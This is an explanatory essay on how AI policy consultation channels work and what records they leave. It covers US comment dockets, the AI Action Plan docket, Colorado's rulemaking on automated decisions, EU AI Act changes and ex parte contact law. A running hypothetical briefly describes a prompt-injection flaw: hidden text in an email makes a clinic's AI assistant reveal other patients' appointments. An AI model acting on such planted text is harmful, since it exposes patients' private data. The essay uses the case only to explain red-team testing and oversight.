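# Public and private channels in AI policy consultation, and what each reveals

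## What a consultation channel is, and the kinds used for AI policy

Public consultation is the practice of asking people outside a government body for their views before that body decides something. Governments consult on taxes, environmental rules and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Companies that build AI systems do something similar when they invite outsiders to test a model before release. A consultation channel is any route by which an outsider's view reaches a body that makes rules or builds AI systems, such as a comment posted on a government website for anyone to read or a private conversation with an official.

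Definitions of consultation differ in how much they require of the body running it. *Public Participation and Consultation*, a guide from PPIAF, an infrastructure advisory facility linked to the World Bank, defines consultation as a two-way flow of information. It distinguishes this from notification, in which a government only announces its plans, and participation, in which interest groups help write the text. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025), which compares AI consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States, uses a five-step scale from the International Association for Public Participation: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. At "consult", a government collects feedback on its analysis, options or decisions, and the public decides only at "empower". Because a government can call an exercise a consultation without replying to anyone, it is safest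 to define consultation weakly, as an organised request for outsiders' views before a decision.

Officials consult partly because they lack information. The people who know what a new model can do, or what a safety test costs, mostly work outside government. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, lists several uses of consultation, including checking facts and finding alternatives that officials had not thought of, such as not regulating. AI makes the lack of information worse. Aaronson and Moreno observe that because the technology changes so fast, officials rely on the academics and business leaders who developed it or invested in it, and that these experts often have a direct interest in whether and how governments regulate.

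Governments also consult so that people will accept the result. A shopkeeper who argued against a rule and lost may still obey it more readily than one who first heard of it from an inspector. OECD's *A Practitioners’ Guide for Engaging Stakeholders in Democratic Deliberation* lists acceptance alongside gathering evidence as a reason to consult, because involvement can make people more willing to accept decisions and comply with them. AI companies have a similar motive, since a product is easier to defend if outsiders have examined it.

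Sometimes the law requires consultation. When the US Congress created the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, in 1935, the government could use it to tell people about new rules, but people had no way to respond through it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to publish most proposed rules and take comments before the final version takes effect. In 2012 the OECD recommended that its members give the public meaningful chances, online and offline, to contribute to draft rules, but the recommendation is not binding.

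Lobbying is an attempt by an interested party to influence an official decision, usually on its own initiative. It overlaps with consultation, since a company that answers an open call is lobbying at the government's invitation, and an uninvited lobbyist may bring information that officials need. In either case, it is useful to ask how candid participants are, meaning how fully and truthfully they say what they know and want. A firm can be truthful without being candid, for example by complaining about the cost of a test without mentioning that it already runs the test every week.

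Regulatory capture is the usual name for the worst outcome, and people often use it loosely for any rule that a company likes. Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) defines it more strictly, as regulation moving consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single favourable decision is not enough. Nor is a gain for the industry, since officials may have made a mistake, or written a rule that served the public and happened to suit the companies too. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that a trade union or campaign group could also capture a regulator, so "industry" is partly shorthand. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to show what the industry did and what it intended, and that depends heavily on the records the consultation channels left.

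### Four ways in which channels differ

Consultation starts with who can take part. Anyone may respond to an open call, but people who never hear of it, or who don't have a free week to read the draft, are in practice excluded. In other channels, someone decides who takes part, such as an official who accepts or declines a meeting or a company that picks its testers.

Channels also differ in who can see a message, which is separate from who can send one. Canada's government, for example, invites comments from the public but, citing privacy, does not publish all of them. The audience matters to the sender too, because a company that writes publicly is also addressing its customers, competitors and staff.

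Consultation channels differ in whether the recipient must respond. A US agency that proposes a binding rule has to consider the comments and explain its decision. An agency that issues a request for information (RFI), an open call for views without a proposed rule, can read the replies without responding to them.

A consultation's record is whatever remains afterwards for people who were not there. A town hall with hundreds of witnesses may leave no transcript, while a private meeting may leave a memo that becomes public two years later through an access-to-documents request, a legal demand for official records such as one made under the US Freedom of Information Act.

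The table sets five common channels against these properties. It gives the usual case, and individual bodies depart from it.

| Channel | Who may enter | Who sees the message | Must the recipient answer? | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open docket or survey (a docket is the official file of a US agency proceeding, including its comments) | Anyone who hears of it in time | Usually everyone, if the body publishes replies | Yes for most proposed US rules; usually no for an RFI or a survey | The comments themselves, or a summary of them |
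| Private meeting | Whoever the official agrees to see | The people in the room | No | A calendar entry or a memo; sometimes nothing |
| Confidential submission (a written view that the recipient agrees not to publish) | Anyone whose request for secrecy the body accepts | The body's own staff | Usually no | A document in closed files; outsiders may see only a count |
| Roundtable (a discussion by invitation) | Invited guests | The other guests | No, though officials may reply on the spot | A headcount, an agenda or an unattributed summary |
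| Red-team call (an invitation to look for faults in an AI system) | Applicants whom the organiser selects | The organiser, and sometimes other testers | Rarely | Whatever the organiser publishes |

One consultation can use several channels at once. In 2023, Australia's industry department published a discussion paper on responsible AI and received 510 submissions. It released 447 of them, because some submitters had asked for confidentiality. It also held eleven roundtables with 204 participants in total and an online town hall with 345. The department published these attendance figures but no details about the participants, and Aaronson and Moreno could not determine who attended.

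### The US federal government and the European Union

In the United States, whether the government must consult the public depends on which part of it is acting. Agencies, the departments and commissions that work under laws passed by Congress, write binding rules through notice and comment, in which they publish a proposal, take written comments and consider them before the rule is final. Some agencies mostly advise. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, for example, asked for comments in 2024 on whether developers should release the weights of powerful models (the numbers that make up a trained system), and then reported to the White House. The White House works through strategy documents and executive orders, which are the president's instructions to the federal government. Neither has to go through notice and comment. If the president's staff want outside views,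 they may issue a request for information (RFI) or invite people to meet with them.

The AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025, drew on both public and private consultation. DLA Piper's *White House unveils US AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary, mentions consultation with industry as well as requests for public comment. The White House received more than 10,000 comments through a public request for information (RFI), which closed in March 2025, and published them. President Trump had ordered the plan in January, allowing 180 days to write it. His science adviser Michael Kratsios, his AI and crypto adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, acting as national security adviser, wrote it. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025) counts more than 90 federal actions in the 23-page plan, under three headings: faster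 innovation, infrastructure such as data centres and power supply, and international diplomacy and security. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, stresses that these are proposals, limited to what federal bodies can do. Trump turned some of them into three executive orders on the same day, covering permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and alleged political bias in the models that the government buys. Another proposal is for the government to run its own red-team call, a "hackathon" in which outsiders would search AI systems for weaknesses.

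Since then the White House has dealt with AI companies more directly. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes a June 2026 order in which Trump asked developers to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the framework for those tests in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted that it was still unpublished in mid-October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September.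 Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of that day's White House gathering as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Reporting lines inside the government have also shifted. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, staff of the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISSI, have been reporting informally to a White House office. The office that receives an outsider's view may therefore not be the one that acts on it.

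The European Union spreads the work over more institutions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, amend and adopt them. National authorities do much of the enforcement. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the EU's general law on AI. It bans a few practices, sets duties for "high-risk" systems in fields such as hiring, education and policing, and sets other duties for model providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and offer them in the EU. These rules apply in stages, starting with the bans in February 2025. The duties on model providers followed that August, a few weeks after the Commission published the general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary text that shows those companies how to comply.

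A recent amendment to the AI Act shows how many channels this arrangement offers. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, citing regulatory burden and problems in putting the Act into practice (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*); several countries were late in naming their authorities, and the technical standards were late too. Parliament and Council reached a deal in May 2026 and adopted the text in June. Most of the high-risk duties now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws start in August 2028 instead of August 2027. A company with an opinion on the delay could have taken it to the Commission, members of Parliament or its own national ministry. Meanwhile, the Commission ran an ordinary open consultation on how to decide which systems count as high-risk. It ran from 19 May to 23 July 2026, according to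 Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so it was open during the final votes.

### One worry, five channels

Imagine a company called Calder, with forty employees, that sells clinics an AI assistant that reads email and books appointments. The assistant runs on a large model that Calder rents from a model provider. Calder's engineers have found that a message containing hidden text can trick the assistant into revealing other patients' appointments. They can reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because the weakness is in the model. A US agency now proposes a rule that would make the seller of such an assistant responsible for every leak. Calder thinks the model provider should be responsible instead. Suppose Calder makes this argument in the same words through every channel it uses, and two years later a journalist tries to find out what it said.

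If Calder used the docket, a researcher can find its signed and dated letter, probably near one in which the model provider argues the opposite. She can also compare the proposed rule with the final one and read the agency's reasons. If the duty moved to the provider, she knows that Calder asked for the change, but not that its letter caused it. Many other firms may have asked too, and someone may have made the case to the agency by phone.

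Suppose instead that Calder's chief executive spent half an hour with an official. Lawyers call this an ex parte contact, a communication between an agency and an interested party outside the public comment process, and some agencies would add a memo about it to the docket. Otherwise the journalist may have only a calendar entry with a date, two names and the words "AI rule". An access-to-documents request might produce the email that arranged the meeting and perhaps some slides, partly blacked out. She learns that Calder had access. In this example the chief executive said nothing that wasn't in the letter, but the journalist can't know that, because the calendar entry would be the same if he had threatened to leave the market.

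She learns even less from a confidential submission. Calder has legitimate reasons to want confidentiality, because its evidence consists of patients' emails and a working method of attack. She can see that the agency received more submissions than it published, as the Australian department did, but she cannot tell whether Calder sent one of the unpublished ones. If the agency later relies on Calder's evidence, she will not be able to check its conclusion.

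At a roundtable, Calder makes its point in front of the model provider. The published summary might record that a participant raised concerns about responsibility in the supply chain, a description that fits almost anyone. But people with opposed interests hear Calder make the point, so the provider can object on the spot, and one of the guests may be willing to talk about it later.

The red-team call comes from the model provider, not the agency. Calder applies, wins a place, and shows the hidden-text trick working on the provider's next model. The finding reaches the people who can fix the fault, but they have no power over the rule. Calder may also have signed an agreement not to discuss the tests. The journalist has to rely on what the provider chooses to publish, possibly one sentence about weaknesses that outside testers found. But if the provider releases the model, she can send it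 an email with hidden text and see what happens, a check that a calendar entry would not have allowed.

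## Public comment dockets in the United States

Calder's journalist did best with the docket because of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that sets out the notice-and-comment procedure. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) notes that most federal agencies must now post their proposals and the comments they receive on the public website regulations.gov. Few federal dockets on AI have gone through the whole procedure, though.

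### How notice and comment works

The agency begins by publishing a notice in the Federal Register. The notice must name the law that gives the agency the power to act, and either print the proposed rule or describe the subjects it will cover. Agencies usually print the full text with a long explanation of why they want the rule. Courts also expect them to disclose the main studies they relied on, so that people can criticise the evidence.

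Anyone may comment on a proposed rule, usually for 30 to 60 days, including non-experts, non-citizens and people the rule does not affect. The agency does not treat comments as votes, so even thousands of objections do not oblige it to change the rule. It may have to redo its calculations, however, if a single comment shows they are wrong.

The Act requires the agency to consider what people submit and to publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Courts have interpreted this to require more. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court said that an agency must respond to significant comments, which roughly means comments that would give it a reason to change the rule if they were right. The agency can answer two hundred similar letters in one paragraph, and it can reject all of them if it explains why. Rejection is common. Alexander Love's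 study of 854 federal rules, summarised by Tran and colleagues, found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment.

The final rule can differ from the proposal, but courts may strike it down if the public could not have anticipated the changes and so had no fair chance to comment on them. The agency normally has to publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect.

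People harmed by the rule can then sue. The judge decides whether the agency had the legal power to make the rule, followed the procedure, and gave reasons supported by the material it had at the time. Whether the rule is wise is not for the judge to decide. The best-known case began in 1981, when the federal highway safety agency dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts, partly because it expected manufacturers to fit belts that drivers could detach. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that this was arbitrary because the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

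The prospect of a lawsuit affects what people write in comments. Courts often refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised with the agency, so a company that expects to sue will put its objections in the docket even if it has no hope of persuading officials. A long technical comment may be meant to inform the agency, to preserve arguments for a lawsuit, or both.

### Why federal agencies mostly ask for information

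Agencies often publish requests for information (RFIs) on the same website as proposed rules and collect responses through the same form. An RFI has no draft text for lawyers to criticize, so commenters address different questions, including some the agency didn't ask. The agency doesn't have to reply, and an RFI doesn't end in a binding decision, so a commenter the agency ignores has nothing to challenge in court. If Calder had sent its letter in response to an RFI, the journalist would still find the letter, but she would have no official reasons to compare with it.

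Most of the federal AI dockets that drew wide attention were RFIs or similar requests. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked about AI accountability in 2023 and about open model weights in 2024, and the White House asked about its AI Action Plan in 2025. One reason is that agencies can write binding rules only under a law that authorizes them to, and Congress has passed no general AI statute like the EU's. The bodies with the most to say about AI in general, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mainly advise, measure and publish voluntary standards.

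Speed is another reason to use a request for information (RFI) instead of a rule. A contested rule commonly takes more than a year from proposal to final text, whereas President Trump gave his staff 180 days to write the AI Action Plan. An RFI also suits an agency that does not yet know what it wants to propose, and an administration that wants fewer rules. Where the government does have the power to bind AI companies, it sometimes doesn't finish its rules or doesn't seek comment before they take effect. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most powerful models report regularly on their training runs and safety tests, but it had issued no final rule when the administration changed four months later. The department has restricted exports of AI chips through rules that took effect before it invited comments, which the law allows for export controls.

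Tran and colleagues assembled 40 federal AI dockets that had led to some official response, counting guidance documents, white papers and reports as responses. They note that many of the proposals and requests for information have not led to regulation. These dockets were not always fully public, and the researchers had to file freedom-of-information requests for 146 comments that agencies had not posted.

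### Colorado's rules on automated decisions and chatbots

Some US states have gone further than the federal government. Colorado's 2026 rulemaking, for example, applies the full procedure to AI. It runs under the state's administrative procedure act, which follows much the same order as the federal one and provides for a public hearing.

Colorado passed a law against discrimination by high-risk AI systems in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with the narrower Automated Decision-Making Technology Act. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the new law covers software that uses personal data to make, guide or assist decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Organisations that use such software, which the law calls deployers, must tell people so, explain decisions that go against them and let them correct wrong data. Small firms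 and charities are not exempt. A second law, the Chatbot Safety Act, requires chatbot operators to estimate users' ages, tell users they are talking to an AI, and have a protocol for conversations about suicide. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The first requires the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to write rules before then, and he has decided to write rules for the second as well, though it doesn't require them.

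The Colorado Department of Law, Attorney General Weiser's office, asked for informal comments from 15 June to 13 July 2026, before it had a draft, using a list of questions (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). It filed its proposed rules on 11 August. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set two comment deadlines. The department would consider any comment that arrived by the hearing on 26 October, but only those that arrived by 4 September could influence the revised draft promised by 23 September. Anyone could also request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposal's official publication.

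The 4 September deadline left 24 days to read the rules and write a useful comment. The interim draft is dated 6 October, almost two weeks later than promised, which left 20 days before the hearing. A trade association with a legal department can keep up with this schedule. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarizes a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, filed on 24 October. Thornhill wanted people to get reasons specific to their case and deployers to keep records of what human reviewers had considered. The department had to consider the comment for the final rules, but by then it had already revised the draft.

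Much of the argument concerned the statute's phrase "materially influences." The law applies only if software materially influences a decision, meaning that its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. The Colorado Department of Law reported in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) that many people in the informal round had asked it to clarify this phrase. It offered two definitions and asked which to adopt. Both presume that a score, ranking or recommendation is a material influence if it concerns the person, the decision-maker saw it, and the decision agrees with it. They differ in how a deployer can overcome that presumption.

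| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When an output is too minor to count | Its effect was trifling or incidental | It was not a substantial factor |
| Whether it matters that other evidence played a bigger role | Not by itself | Yes, if that role was significantly larger |
| Evidence that can defeat the presumption | The reviewer recorded a judgment before seeing the output, never saw it, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade average | The reviewer independently studied substantial other information that supported the decision, understood the subject and had authority to decide |

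Suppose a lender's software gives an applicant a poor score and recommends refusal. The loan officer sees the score, reads the applicant's bank statements and refuses the loan. Both standards start with a presumption against the lender. To rebut it under Standard 1, the lender would need something like a note that the officer wrote before seeing the score, and few officers write such notes. Under Standard 2, it could point to the bank statements, the officer's training and her authority to approve the loan. Most lenders could do that, so Standard 2 leaves more decisions outside the law.

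The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, commented in every round. Its *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (2026) is dated 13 July, and it commented again on 4 September and in a third letter for the hearing. In the third letter, Crenshaw (2026) supports the department's adoption of Standard 2 on the Chamber's behalf and credits the October draft with accepting consistently applied cut-offs as a defence. That defence appeared under Standard 1 in August, so the department seems to have kept the more lenient definition and added a defence from the stricter one.

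Crenshaw still objected to the presumption, arguing that it would cover a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software, and so "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". He has a point, since a good tool and a good reviewer should often agree. But a reviewer who copies the software's answer will also agree with it, and an outsider can't tell the two apart. The deployer has records that could show the difference, which is a reason to require the deployer to produce them.

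The Chamber mainly wanted the obligations to start at least twelve months after the final rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that, on the day of the hearing, technology, banking and other business groups also complained about the tight schedule. The October draft kept the start date of 1 January 2027. According to Crenshaw, the department offered only a statement that Weiser would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which would not bind him later. The Chamber also wanted deployers to disclose categories of data sources instead of naming each one, and to be able to withhold the software's final scores, which it said could help fraudsters work out how a model operates.

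The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public interest research centre, disagreed with those who thought the draft presumed too much against deployers. It filed jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in July and again on the day of the hearing. In July, EPIC (2026) applauded the department for using its powers to protect consumers. By the hearing, EPIC regarded the proposed rules as a step forward but thought they still gave deployers too many ways to escape their duties. Its lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would "allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. Standard 2 makes that easier than Standard 1 would have.

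The department published drafts in August and October, so an outsider can see what it changed and read the comments that arrived in between. The department changed the definition the way the Chamber wanted, but didn't do what the Chamber wanted on the start date or the presumption itself. The change to the definition doesn't show that the Chamber persuaded the department, which had put the choice to everyone and may have heard better arguments for the same option from other commenters. But the comments are public, so someone could count who asked for Standard 2 and look for the department's reasons. The list of changes above also comes from the Chamber, which had an interest in thanking the department for some things and complaining about the rest.

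### The AI Action Plan docket

The best-studied US docket on AI began on 6 February 2025, when the White House's science and technology office published an RFI asking the public what the AI Action Plan should include. NITRD, the federal office for computing research that ran the docket, describes the plan's aims as sustaining "America's AI dominance" and keeping burdensome requirements from hampering companies. The RFI closed on 15 March, 37 days later. The White House gave the period as seven weeks, which is right only if counted from the president's order of 23 January.

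The responses were not public until 24 April. On 18 March the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that more than 8,700 had arrived but none were visible because officials had to review them first. Several companies and industry groups had meanwhile posted their own submissions, so for nearly six weeks journalists describing what Americans had told the White House had to rely largely on organisations that had chosen to publish.

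Officials eventually published 10,068 responses, after removing submissions they considered duplicates or off-topic. They also removed proprietary and copyrighted material and sensitive personal or medical information. These precautions are sensible, but proprietary material is where a company would put facts that its rivals don't know.

Individuals sent 9,313 of the responses, about 93%, and organisations sent the other 755. The individual count comes from *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that promotes innovation. IFP used an AI model to extract recommendations from the responses and build a searchable database. About 95% of the individual submissions concerned AI and copyright, and many of these discussed the effect on artists. Around 40% of the individual submissions were anonymous or used an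 obvious pseudonym, and IFP judged more than 90% to be very short, negative and without substance.

That last judgment depends on what one is looking for. IFP wanted policy ideas, so it concentrated on 721 submissions from organisations, which yielded 4,784 recommendations. An illustrator who writes that a company used her drawings without asking has reported a grievance and, if true, a fact, though she has not proposed a policy. The copyright figure covers only those who heard about the RFI and felt strongly enough to write, and organised campaigns can produce many similar letters, so it does not show that 95% of Americans care mainly about copyright.

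IFP sorted the recommendations into 20 topics, including infrastructure, with 1,129 recommendations, and collecting evidence about AI's risks, with 605. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, wrote more than other types of organisation about infrastructure, deregulation and engagement abroad. IFP describes them as "avoiding" ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks, but the word compares a group of a few companies with everyone else and does not fit each company equally well. Anthropic, for instance, told the White House that developers should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks.

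That example comes from *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper. The lead author, former IBM executive Paulo Carvão, and two Harvard students closely read 45 responses from companies, investors, trade associations and civil society groups, then used a language model to classify the whole set. They gave each response up to two of six "worldviews", including "accelerationist", for people who want speed and few rules, and "public interest AI", for people concerned with rights and fair access. They discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including a plea to build data centres in Utah. That left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 from "civil society".

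In this docket, Google, Meta and OpenAI all wanted the federal government to override state AI laws, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, defended what the states were doing. The companies had no single position on open models. Meta and IBM argued that publishing model weights helps the US, whereas Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some model weights.

The machine classification is harder to trust. Carvão and colleagues compared two models before choosing one, and the two agreed on the type of organisation about 99% of the time and on worldview about 85%. Agreement does not show that either model was right, although the researchers corrected some errors by hand, such as a Microsoft engineer's personal comment that the model had filed under Microsoft. The categories are a bigger problem. "Civil society" includes individuals, such as illustrators, and civil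 rights groups, but also JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and every trade association, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The researchers also instructed the model to label a response "national security hawk" if it stressed American leadership in the context of international competition. The RFI had asked how to sustain American dominance, so a company could get the label by repeating the question, without having any particular views about defence.

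### Comparing the comments with the finished plan

Two groups of researchers have compared the finished plan with what people had asked for. The IAPP looked at the 755 responses from organisations and checked which of the plan's proposals matched common requests. Both the plan and the common requests included training workers, teaching people about AI, building data centres and power supply, and working with private companies. The plan also relied heavily on NIST, whose voluntary guide to managing AI risks many organisations had praised. But it made "woke AI" a priority, which only a few organisations had raised, and left out guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and safeguards for high-risk uses, which many had asked for.

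Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, studied the same question statistically. They counted how often terms appeared in the responses and used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a subject. They compared responses from individuals, universities, companies and others with the finished plan. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effects on people's lives, while the other groups were more concerned with its development. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, and individuals' concerns were less prominent.

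In both comparisons, the largest gap is copyright, which nearly all the individuals wrote about and the plan does not mention. When Trump launched the plan, he took the opposite view to most of the individuals, warning that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation. So the White House knew about the issue and kept it out of the plan, and the docket cannot show why.

Matching topics between the comments and the plan can't establish that companies wrote it, because topic models detect what a comment is about but are bad at detecting which side it takes. An artist who wants payment and a developer who wants to train on her work for free both write about copyright, and a plan that favoured either would match both. The same goes for export controls, which Anthropic wanted to tighten and the Chamber of Commerce wanted to keep from becoming too burdensome.

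Trump announced his aims in January, before anyone commented, and the RFI repeated them. Companies had good reason to describe their requests in the administration's terms, so some of the resemblance between their letters and the plan may reflect the government's influence on the companies. Some of the gaps between the letters and the plan exist because the plan lists actions for federal agencies, while a privacy law or a new copyright exception would need Congress.

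Analysts disagree about whether the plan's approach to state AI laws matches what commenters requested. The plan tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they hand out certain funds, which puts pressure on states to regulate less. The IAPP lists this among the ideas that departed from the themes of the comments, but Carvão and colleagues found that overriding state laws was among the most common industry requests. Both can be right, because companies asked for a national law and the White House, which can't pass one, found a weaker substitute. Whether that grants the request depends on how broadly one describes it.

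The White House also consulted industry outside the docket, and a company with that kind of access might have got its way whether or not it had submitted a comment. Readers can compare Colorado's drafts from before and after the comments, but an RFI offers no earlier text, so nobody outside the White House can say which sentences of the plan, if any, the 10,068 responses changed. Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture requires action and intent by the industry, so the resemblance that Karakanta and colleagues found does not establish capture, but it is a reason to investigate further.

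### What commenters put in a docket and what they leave out

A docket is a good place to find positions that commenters are willing to defend in public, because comments are usually signed and dated, and anyone can quote them later. If Anthropic were to oppose mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities, a critic could cite its March 2025 letter, including the condition it attached. A researcher can also follow one commenter through several rounds, as with the Chamber in Colorado, and see which requests it repeated after the department rejected them.

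Dockets are also a good place to find alliances. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay signed the same comments in July and October, so they had presumably settled any differences first. Tech Brew's *Everybody has opinions on Trump's forthcoming AI Action Plan* (2025) lists Paul McCartney, the governor of New York and OpenAI's Sam Altman among those who had written or co-signed responses to the White House. Other alliances are visible only in what the comments say, such as that of Meta and IBM on open models. Trade associations make alliances harder to identify. The Chamber says it represents more than three million businesses, but an official can't tell from its letters how many of them care about automated decisions, or whether some would prefer the stricter rule because it would hurt a competitor.

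Priorities are much harder to infer. Crenshaw's October letter makes requests about timing, the presumption, data sources, access to scores and human review, all in the same tone and with the same kind of legal argument. If Weiser had offered the Chamber one of them in exchange for silence on the others, the letter would not have helped him guess which it would choose. Adding a request to a written comment takes only a paragraph, so people ask for a lot.

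Fallback positions sometimes appear in public comments, and the Chamber's letter is unusually open about them. The Chamber asks for twelve months' delay or a grace period, or at minimum staged deadlines. If the department has no power to grant a delay, the Chamber wants the rules to promise lenient enforcement and a chance to correct violations. But these are only the fallbacks it was willing to let Weiser read. The Chamber did not say what its members could actually manage by 1 January, which would have weakened its case for each request.

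Commenters are least likely to disclose facts that would hurt them, because competitors, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers can all read the docket. The Chamber reasonably complained that Colorado had published no estimate of compliance costs, but the businesses that will pay those costs are in the best position to estimate them, and a firm that expects them to be small gains nothing by saying so. The frontier developers' reluctance to discuss evidence of risks in the AI Action Plan docket may have a similar cause, or they may just have answered the question they were asked, which was about dominance and burdens.

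In its August notice, the Colorado department came close to asking developers whether they had done any testing. It invited views on whether a developer that had done none should have to admit it. Such a developer can reply at length, and perhaps correctly, about cost, trade secrets and the difficulty of defining a test without mentioning that it hasn't run one.

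## Private meetings, confidential submissions and closed roundtables in the United States

A developer that does not want to admit in a public comment that it never tested its model can still tell an official in private. US law allows most such conversations. Whether an outsider can later learn that one took place depends on the stage of the rulemaking, which office the official works in and, often, the official's own habits.

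### What officials must record

The Administrative Procedure Act bans ex parte contact when officials act like judges, for example in a formal hearing over a licence, but not in ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, defined ex parte contacts in a 2014 recommendation as written or oral communications about a rule's substance that do not go into the docket when they occur. Calder's email to an official about who should pay for leaks would count, but its phone call to ask when the rule is due would not.

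The treatment of private meetings depends mainly on whether the agency has published its proposal. Before publication, officials may meet whomever they like and need not keep a record. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), whose recommendations are not binding, advised against restricting these early meetings because agencies need information to write a sensible draft. After publication, ACUS thinks agencies should put in the docket a written summary of every substantive conversation, with its date, place and participants. If an official hears something new and important after the comment deadline and intends to rely on it, ACUS says the agency should disclose it and consider reopening comments.

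A final rule that departs too far from the proposal may not survive in court. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) points out that agencies therefore try to have the rule almost finished before they publish the proposal. They make many of their main choices when they have to keep the fewest records.

The law on private contacts after an agency proposes a rule comes mainly from two rulings by the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*, from 1977, concerned limits on the films and sports that pay-cable channels could show. Henry Geller, a former general counsel of the Commission, told the court that lobbyists had rushed to the commissioners whenever news of their private deliberations leaked. The Commission replied that Geller had made private contacts too. The judges ordered the Commission to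 list every contact. It filed more than 60 pages, but the judges still could not tell what anyone had said. Between the last public argument in October 1974 and the adoption of the rules in March 1975, broadcasters had met Commission staff about 18 times, cable companies nine times, and film and sports interests five times each. The public interest groups in the case had not met them at all.

The judges objected that they could not review a decision without knowing what people had told the agency, and that opponents could not correct a claim they had never heard. They also noticed a Commission document recording that broadcasters had privately described rules they "could live with". If the broadcasters had asked for something else in public, the public debate was a "sham". The court struck down the cable rules and ordered a hearing into what visitors had told the Commission. It also ruled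 that once an agency has published a proposal, its officials should refuse to discuss it with interested parties, and that if a conversation happens anyway, a summary must go into the public file.

That rule did not last long in its strict form. In 1978 the Supreme Court told lower courts to stop adding procedures that Congress had not required, and the D.C. Circuit took a much more relaxed view in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). The case concerned Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits on sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, complained about nine meetings held after the comment period. The EPA had recorded seven of them. The other two were a briefing for Senate staff, which the agency said it had forgotten to note, and a White House meeting with President Carter.

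The judges refused to ban such meetings or to require a note of each one. They reasoned that the officials who write rules are unelected, so part of their legitimacy comes from being open to the people they regulate. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA could not base a rule on information outside the docket. The agency therefore had to record only conversations of central relevance to the rule, and it could decide which ones were. The judges admitted that a president might secretly push an agency from one rule to another that the evidence supported equally well, and that no court could tell.

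On this reasoning, the docket has to include the facts an agency uses but doesn't have to record the pressure people put on it. If Calder's chief executive gives the agency a figure for the cost of leaks and the agency relies on it, the docket has to include that figure, but it may not have to include any threat he makes to move the company to Canada.

Some agencies require more disclosure than the courts do. The Federal Communications Commission allows meetings on most of its rules, but the visitor must file a memo, normally within two business days, that names everyone present and summarises the arguments. The Commission bans most contact in the last days before a vote. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates freight railways, used to have a general ban on private contact. Its *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings* (2018) allows meetings as long as the Board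 discloses them. A visitor who writes the memo can choose what to stress, but opponents can read it within days and respond.

### White House review, trade secrets and advisory committees

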